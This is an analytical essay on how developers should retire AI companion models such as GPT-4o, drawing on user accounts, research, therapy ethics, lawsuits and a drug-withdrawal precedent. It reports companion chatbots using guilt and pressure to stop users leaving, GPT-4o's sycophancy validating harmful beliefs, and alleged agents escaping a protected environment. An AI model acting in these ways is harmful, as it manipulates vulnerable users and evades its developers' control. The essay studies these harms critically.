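Some users try to take the companion with them. They save their old chats, write a description of its personality or ask the chatbot to write one, and paste this into another service along with the memories they care about most. One person told a Reddit community, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid", a companion app. Another managed to "partially 'reincarnate'" a companion on Google's Gemini. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, who quote both, found that people often spoke of transferring a companion's "essence".

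Other users keep the model and replace the app. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users were setting up their own versions through the API. This gives a closer copy because the same model writes the replies, but the user has to supply the memories and instructions and pay for each use. Anyone still relying on such a copy will lose the companion a second time when OpenAI shuts down the last dated versions in January 2027.

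Copying the old model's behaviour gives a translator what they need and does no harm, but for someone attached to a companion, a copy may ease the loss and also prolong the dependence. A copy that works gives the person comfort during a hard time and perhaps a chance to let go at their own pace. If it only partly works, they may keep trying to repair it, as some Reddit users did. Even a good copy depends on another company, which can withdraw its model too.

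Other people have decided against a replacement. One person agreed on "hard rules" with a separate, non-romantic AI assistant, including "no looking for a replacement character", and stuck to them. What helped most, they wrote, was that "I did not stay alone in my own head with it". But that person had chosen to leave, and the same rules might feel cruel to someone who had just lost a companion against their will. Nobody seems to have tracked whether people who rebuild a companion do better than people who don't.

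A developer should still let people export everything. Withholding the files would also hurt users who want a keepsake or need their work, and determined users can rebuild a character from memory anyway. But the developer shouldn't advertise the successor as the same companion or urge attached users to make a copy. It could tell them that another model may resemble the old one but won't be the same, and suggest that they decide beforehand how long they will keep trying to recreate it.

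### Designing companions that are meant to end

Poonsiriwong and colleagues would prefer that companies plan for the ending when they design the companion. They propose four principles and illustrate them with mock-ups of an app whose companion is a small cloud, which they chose because clouds form and disappear.

- **Closure, not ambiguous loss.** The ending should be explicit, and the user should have a say in it. In the mock-up, the app notices that a shy user has contacted a friend and invites them to consider ending the connection.
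- **Restoration, not rumination.** People need room to mourn and encouragement to get on with their lives. After the ending, the app reminds the user of things they have managed, such as introducing themselves to new classmates.
- **Practice, not artificial intimacy.** Role-play should prepare people for real relationships. A user who is nervous about approaching someone at lunch rehearses with a character, under a clear "Roleplay mode" label and with an exit button always in view.
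- **Relatedness, not dependency.** The companion should lead people towards other people. The app suggests writing to a friend the user hasn't talked to in a while and opens a box for the message.

The team acknowledges that these proposals are untested. The closure principle draws on the finding that people who ended the relationship themselves tended to move on more easily. But those people may have been readier to leave, so an invitation to leave might not help everyone else. In one mock-up, the companion proposes the ending, so some users might try to talk it out of leaving.

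The principles also depend on the user having somebody to turn to. The team acknowledges that some people use a companion because they have no accepting community, and that for some it is the only place where they can safely talk about their sexuality or gender. An 80-year-old widower who is asked to contact an old friend may have outlived all his friends. An adult who just enjoys the conversations may find the whole approach patronising. The explicit ending, the labels and the exit button seem worth trying soon, but a company should be much more careful about telling people when they have outgrown their companion.

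### Apps that make it harder to leave

Some companion apps do almost the opposite of what the MIT team proposes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with each chatbot before saying it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies per app and counted those that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving.

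| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% across the first five apps, or 31% with Flourish included. The replies fell into six types: the chatbot suggested the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, implied it would suffer, pressed them to answer a question, ignored the goodbye, or acted as if it could physically stop them.

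In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a plain farewell, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. After "I exist solely for you", they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

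These were short conversations with a chatbot that was new to the participants, so they can't show how the tactics affect someone after a year. The audit also doesn't prove that the companies intended any of this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and some of the possessive replies may have come from the way a character was written. But the companies are responsible for what their apps do, and Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, shows that a companion app can let people leave without these tactics. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, so the tactic may not benefit the companies.

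A manipulative reply would be especially bad in a user's last conversation with a retiring companion. Before announcing a retirement, a developer could send the model several hundred goodbyes and read the replies. If none of 200 replies is manipulative, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. That might still mean hundreds of people if tens of thousands say goodbye, so the developer should also explicitly instruct the model to accept a farewell.

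### What the rules for ending therapy add

Therapists have long had to end relationships that clients would like to continue. *Termination and Abandonment* (Barnett and Coffman, 2015) explains that they have no duty to treat anyone indefinitely and don't need the client's permission to stop. But they must discuss any remaining needs openly, refer the client to someone else and allow enough time to arrange the referral. A therapist who simply stops has abandoned the client. In *Capps v. Valk* (1962), an American court held that a health professional who leaves a patient without notice and a chance to find someone else may be liable for the consequences.

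Other professional bodies make similar demands. The American Counseling Association (ACA) requires counsellors to discuss the ending with clients beforehand and, when necessary, recommend other providers. Another part of the ACA code requires them to prepare a "professional will", which arranges the transfer of clients and records if the counsellor dies or stops practising. Ontario's psychotherapy regulator, CRPO, expects therapists who close a practice to make reasonable efforts to tell clients why. In Britain, the *Breaks and endings video transcript* from BACP, the main counselling association, advises counsellors to raise planned endings at the start of the relationship. BACP's newest rules, the *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026*, also require members to tell people about changes to the service and about alternatives.

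These rules are useful for planning because they are written for relationships that may have to end, and they cover how to end them decently. But they are professional standards rather than the results of trials. A chatbot company also isn't a therapist, and most of its users don't need therapy.

| What therapists do | What a company could do for every user | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
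| Raise the ending at the start | Give an earliest end date at launch | Very little |
| Explain the reason | Put it in the retirement notice | Very little |
| Pass on records | Offer a full export | Help with deciding what matters |
| Plan for their own absence | Name who would handle data and notices if the company failed | Possibly anyone willing to run the model |
| Refer the client to someone else | List services by country, language and cost | A judgement about which one suits this person |
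| Talk through the ending | Publish a guide, and offer a conversation with a trained person on request | Someone who already knows the user |

The first four mostly involve writing and software, so they cost about the same for a thousand users as for a million. Referral is harder to do well. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, expects healthy people to cope with losing a favourite chatbot but says that others are losing "their support system". A list of private therapists is little use to a person who turned to GPT-4o because they couldn't afford one. The company should therefore include free helplines and peer groups, and check that these are taking new people.

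Conversations with a trained person are the only item whose cost rises steeply with the number of users, but few people would probably ask for one. Suppose 100,000 people use the model and 5% of them want to talk for 45 minutes, with staff who cost $60 an hour:

5,000 conversations × 0.75 hours × $60 = $225,000

That is 3,750 hours of work, or about 25 people working full time for a month. A large developer could afford it, and it would cost less than the $380,000 a year spent on hardware in the earlier example of keeping one model available. An outside counselling service should run the conversations and keep the records to itself, because users may not speak freely to the company that is taking the model away.

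Help should continue after the model is retired. Therapy clients' reactions to an ending sometimes surface later, as complaints or attempts to resume contact, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *Managing the end of therapeutic relationships*. A developer could keep the service open for three months afterwards and train support staff to recognise that an angry email about a missing model may come from someone who is grieving.

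## Retiring a model because it is harmful

The case for long notice and gradual handovers depends on people being able to keep using the model safely in the meantime. When a developer retires a model because it harms people, every extra week of use exposes them to more harm. But the users most attached to the model may also be the ones it harms most, and suddenly losing it could endanger them too.

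Brandon Estrella says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him manage chronic pain and make peace with his parents. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026), that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Nobody can know what would have happened to Estrella without the model, and the Raines' claims are unproven. But if both accounts are right, GPT-4o helped one suicidal person and harmed another through the same kind of closeness, and OpenAI couldn't have identified which user was being harmed from how often each used it.

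### GPT-4o's safety record

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made GPT-4o absurdly flattering. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, the model replied that they might be closer to that than they realised. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied some that celebrated hunger, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

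OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of slightly different answers. People often like answers that agree with them, so this kind of training can reward flattery. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that managers overrode an internal team's warning about an update's sycophancy because they prioritized engagement.

Withdrawing the update was easy because it was only days old and few people can have grown attached to it. But OpenAI went back to a March version that was still sycophantic, and people kept using that version for months.

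The Raines filed the first wrongful death case against OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November. Fortune (2025) reported the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Five of the eight cases concern deaths, including those of two teenagers. The plaintiffs in the other three say that ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions.

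The plaintiffs' lawyers say all eight cases involve GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. They object to the model's flattery, its human-like manner, its memory for intimate details and the way it kept conversations going. Adam Raine died on 11 April, about two weeks before the withdrawn update came out, so the update can't have caused his death.

In February 2026 a judge brought twelve cases together and left a thirteenth for the trial judge to consider (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

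A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because under strict product liability a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this doctrine and argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability.

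State governments have also sued OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general filed complaints on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users and made them dependent.

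### How strong the evidence is

The lawsuits don't show how often GPT-4o harmed people. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. *Raine v. OpenAI*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, cites a November 2025 Wired report that in a given week about 0.15% of users showed suicidal thoughts or plans and about 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. Many of these users were probably unwell before they started using ChatGPT.

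The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model for over a year, so it would probably account for most cases even if it were no worse than other models.

The conversations are better evidence, because they show how the model responded when someone was in danger. The scripted tests in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also found that GPT-4o was sometimes bad at noticing a crisis. Together, these findings are a good reason to restrict a model or withdraw it early, but we can't use them to reliably estimate how many people the withdrawal would protect.

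Removing GPT-4o did not end the alleged harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father alleges that Mathias asked ChatGPT in late March whether he should kill himself, and that it didn't end the conversation. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the app six weeks earlier. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, expects the case to join the others, so the total of 33 shouldn't be read as a count of GPT-4o's victims.

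### The reasons OpenAI gave and the reasons reported

OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was retiring GPT-4o because usage was low and its successors were better. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, cited people briefed on the decision who said that officials were removing the model partly because they found its potential for harm hard to contain and wanted users on safer alternatives.

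The sources are anonymous, but the account fits what Sam Altman said publicly in October 2025, when he described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

It fits less well with OpenAI's decision to leave GPT-4o in the API for eleven more months. The company may have thought the danger came mostly from long, personal conversations in ChatGPT, which are rare in business software. But some attached users were already rebuilding their companions through the API, without the safeguards OpenAI had added to the app.

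If harm was one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring GPT-4o, users deserved to know. People who hear only that a model is unpopular may look for another copy of it. Knowing that it tends to agree with false beliefs would give them a reason to be careful with the copy, and perhaps to talk to a friend about what the model has told them. OpenAI may have feared insulting people who loved GPT-4o, some of whom regard the concern about mental health as a moral panic, but it could have described the risk without suggesting that everyone attached to the model was ill.

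### Danger to users, to other people and to the public

How long a developer can reasonably wait depends on who is in danger.

| Danger | Who bears the risk | Reasonable delay | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the user | Mostly people who want to keep the model | Possibly weeks, if sudden removal is also dangerous | Close it to new users and add safeguards |
| To third parties | People who never agreed to the risk | Days at most, if the model itself is the cause | Suspend the accounts involved |
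| From misuse or loss of control | Potentially anyone | None | Cut off the dangerous ability |

If a model mainly endangers its users, they have a say in what happens to it, because adults may take some risks with their own health. The danger can come from medical advice as well as attachment. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes a claim, still untested in court, that ChatGPT helped a woman taper off her epilepsy medicine before her death. A developer that finds its model gives dangerous medical advice should block that advice immediately, since nobody needs time to adjust to losing it.

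A third party gets nothing from the model and hasn't accepted any risk. Fortune (2025) reported on a lawsuit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. According to the complaint, he was already mentally unstable when he encountered ChatGPT running GPT-4o. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers another lawsuit, in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write fake clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and clients.

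Retiring GPT-4o would do little to stop the stalker, because newer models can write convincing reports too. Suspending his account would do more, and so might warning the woman or the police. According to Edelson, OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert police about one user who later carried out a shooting. In a case over the shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

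The case for delaying retirement is much weaker when a model repeatedly strengthens users' delusions about other people than when users endanger only themselves. There is still some reason to delay, because a deluded person who suddenly loses a confidant may become more dangerous. The developer should address that risk by getting help to the person rather than keeping the model available to everyone.

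The last kind of danger is that people use a model for something like a cyberattack, or that the model acts outside its developer's control. In November 2026 four campaign groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over such incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform. It also alleges that OpenAI didn't notice for days.

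When a model has a dangerous ability, the possible victims are strangers, and their number has no obvious limit. Notice would also give people who are misusing the model time to finish what they are doing. The distress of attached users is still real, but it can't justify another week of access to the dangerous ability. Often these users don't need that ability. A companion doesn't have to run programs or browse the web, so a developer may be able to remove those tools and let users keep talking to the model. If the developer can't remove the dangerous ability separately, it should withdraw the model and help its users afterwards.

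### Alosetron: a drug that came back

In February 2000 the FDA approved alosetron, which Glaxo Wellcome sold as Lotronex, for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. In severe cases, people may hardly leave home for fear of not reaching a toilet. Alosetron slows the bowel, and in randomised trials it relieved symptoms more often than a placebo did. Some patients whom no other treatment had helped could work or travel again.

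Within months, doctors were reporting severe constipation and ischaemic colitis, damage to part of the bowel caused by too little blood. The FDA and the company first tried stronger warnings, including a leaflet for every patient. By 10 November the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases, 49 of them colitis. Ten patients had needed surgery and three had died. The FDA and Glaxo Wellcome discussed restricting the drug but couldn't agree on how, and on 28 November the company withdrew it.

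Patients who had done well on alosetron lost it with almost no warning. Many wrote to the FDA, and some formed the Lotronex Action Group to campaign for its return. In April 2002 an FDA advisory committee heard from patients in public and reviewed the evidence again. That June the FDA allowed the drug back on several conditions:

- Only women with severe, long-lasting symptoms that other treatments hadn't relieved could take it.
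- They started on half the original daily dose and had to stop if a higher dose didn't help within four weeks.
- Doctors had to enrol in a special programme and confirm that they could recognise and manage the complications.
- Doctor and patient both signed an agreement that set out the risks.
- Pharmacists could fill a prescription only if it carried the programme's sticker.

Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that nobody could predict which patients would develop colitis, so even careful selection would leave some at risk. A review of the programme's first nine years found about one case of colitis for every 1,000 years of patient use, and patients generally recovered after stopping alosetron promptly. Far fewer people took the drug than before. The restrictions probably excluded some patients who would have benefited, along with many who didn't need it.

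OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days in August 2025, rather than after eighteen months, and the main condition for using it was a paid subscription. OpenAI didn't ask who needed the model or warn people about sycophancy before they selected it. It later began passing sensitive conversations to another model, which was closer to a medical precaution.

### What restricted access to a chatbot would require

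A developer could offer a harmful model to a limited group of informed users, as the FDA did with alosetron. It would need at least the following:

- **Evidence of benefit.** Some users would have to do better with the model than with its successor, preferably in a randomised comparison.
- **Narrow eligibility.** The programme would admit only adults who already depend on the model and have seriously tried an alternative. It would exclude people with a history of psychosis unless a clinician agreed.
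- **Specific warnings.** "This model may agree with you when you are wrong, including about your health" is more useful than a general notice that AI makes mistakes. Users should confirm every few months that they still accept the risk.
- **Reduced exposure.** The developer could limit long sessions, turn off features that seem to make the harm worse, and send conversations about suicide to a safer model.
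- **An outside check.** A clinician, or a friend whom the user has named, would need to notice if the person was getting worse.
- **A rule for stopping.** The developer would say in advance what would end one person's access and what would end the whole programme.

The outside check is the hardest and most important part. A woman taking alosetron could feel abdominal pain and stop taking it. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that he has made a great discovery may feel better than he has in years. He would happily sign an agreement about the risks and report in every survey that the model was doing him good.

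Such checks would cost money and intrude on users' privacy. A 20-minute conversation each month, at the $60 an hour assumed earlier for support staff, would add $20 per person, doubling the price of a basic subscription. Clinicians would cost more. Some people would also refuse to let anyone else know about the relationship.

Restricted access seems defensible for a small number of adults whom someone else can watch over, if there is good evidence that the model helps them. GPT-4o didn't meet that standard. Someone who uses the model to cope with suicidal thoughts may have the strongest case for needing it and also face the greatest risk from it, so a company shouldn't decide that case alone.

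### How long to wait: a worked example

When both keeping and removing a model can hurt people, a developer can compare the two harms:

total harm = harm per week of continued access × weeks of delay + harm caused by removal

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people depend on the model. A "crisis" is a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital. Removing the model today would cause 12 crises. Removing it after two weeks of warning people and arranging support would cause 8, after four weeks 6, and after eight weeks 4.5. The last three columns show total crises for different levels of harm from continued access.

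| Delay | Crises from removal | Total at 0.25 a week | Total at 1 a week | Total at 3 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 weeks | 8 | 8.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 weeks | 6 | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| 8 weeks | 4.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 28.5 |

If continued access causes one crisis a week, waiting just over seven weeks does as much harm as removing the model today, and waiting longer does more. The best delay is shorter, somewhere between two and four weeks, because later weeks of preparation help less than the first ones.

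Changing only the weekly harm changes how long the developer should wait. At three crises a week, the developer should withdraw the model at once. At one crisis every four weeks, the best delay in the table is eight weeks. At that rate, the harms wouldn't balance until about 32 weeks, assuming preparation never reduces the harm from removal below 4.

A developer probably couldn't tell these cases apart in time. In surveys, about 0.6% of American adults report attempting suicide in a given year. Among 100,000 people, that is between 11 and 12 attempts a week, even if no chatbot contributes. If the developer learned of every attempt, three extra a week would still take about five weeks to stand out from chance variation, and one extra a week would take about 45. By then the decision would be long overdue, so the developer has to rely on reading harmful conversations and testing how the model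 responds.

The harm from removal is just as uncertain, because Do and colleagues' estimate for suicidal expression was compatible with no increase. As with opioid tapering, removal may be most dangerous for people whose original distress persists.

A developer can reduce some of the harm immediately, before settling these questions. Closing the model to new users doesn't harm existing users and stops more people from becoming attached. Sending dangerous conversations to a safer model reduces the weekly harm. If such steps cut the example's three crises a week to one, a delay of two to four weeks would be the best choice instead of a mistake. If they didn't work within days, the developer should retire the model without waiting longer.

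The example counts only crises among dependent users. Counting any harm that continued access causes to other people would shorten the delay further.

### Whether guarantees make companies slower to act

A developer that has promised to keep a model for a year may hesitate to withdraw it after three months. Even if the promise has a safety exception, the developer's lawyers may want proof of harm before relying on it, because customers could claim that the company broke its promise. An exception that applies on "credible evidence of serious harm" would let the developer act sooner than one that requires proof that the model caused an injury.

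Guarantees also give organised users a stronger argument. By August 2025 the press had reported on users suffering delusions, yet OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of the protests. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, says the company should have acted faster. A written guarantee would have made subscribers even harder to resist. But OpenAI had given no guarantee at that point and yielded anyway, so refusing to make promises doesn't protect a company from pressure.

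The most troubling drawback of a guarantee is that it can give a company a reason to hide its safety motives. If the company has to declare a model harmful to withdraw it early, the declaration may help people who are suing. California courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by showing that a defendant fixed a problem afterwards. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this protection doesn't cover strict product liability, which is among the main claims against OpenAI. A company might therefore keep a harmful model running until its guarantee expired, then give low usage as the reason for retiring it.

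A company could also falsely cite safety to escape its promise, so outsiders need some evidence whether or not it gives safety as the reason. Legislators could bar the use of safety notices as evidence in court, which would reduce the legal risk of being honest, but injured people would then lose evidence that may help them prove a claim.

These are good reasons to limit what a guarantee covers, but not to avoid guarantees. A company can promise to keep a model for a year unless it is harmful, and separately promise to help users whatever the reason for retiring the model. This help would not require the company to keep a dangerous model running. It could include a full export, a tested successor, an explanation for users prepared in advance and a contract with an outside counselling service.

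Preparing this before launch also makes a quick withdrawal less damaging. In the worked example, if advance planning achieved as much as two weeks of preparation, immediate removal would cause 8 crises instead of 12. At one crisis a week, waiting two more weeks would prevent two crises but cause two others, so the developer would gain nothing by waiting. Planning can't remove the shock of a sudden loss, and nobody has measured how much it helps chatbot users. But most of these preparations are also useful in an ordinary retirement, so little of the work is wasted if there is no emergency.

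### Who should approve an exception

The people who run the product shouldn't have the final say on retiring a harmful model, because they lose users when a popular model goes. The reported decision to override the warning about the April 2025 update shows how concern about engagement can prevail inside a company.

A company's safety team should be able to suspend a model the same day without outside approval, but keeping a model available after the team has asked for its removal should require advance approval from an independent panel. A mistaken suspension still hurts people, but the company can bring the model back if it has kept the weights, whereas leaving a harmful model available could lead to deaths that nobody can reverse.

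The panel would review a suspension within about 30 days. It could check whether the evidence supported the stated reason, require more help for users, or recommend restricted access. It shouldn't be able to force a company to run a model the company considers dangerous. The company should publish the panel's conclusions, leaving out anything that would identify a user or help someone misuse a model.

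When the danger is to users, the panel should include clinicians, someone who has depended on a chatbot and someone whose family a chatbot has harmed. When the danger is cyberattacks or loss of control, security specialists and a government agency would be more useful. OpenAI already has a wellbeing council, which it says it has consulted about supporting attached users. But OpenAI convened the council, which advises the company and has no power to refuse its request.

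A regulator would have more authority than a panel, as the FDA did with alosetron, but the FDA had trial results and years of experience with drugs. Courts are too slow, since the cases against OpenAI may last years. Until a regulator can take on the job, companies could jointly fund a panel whose members they don't choose. Small developers could use it too, because a companion app with 5,000 users can't fund its own panel but can harm each user just as much as a larger one can.
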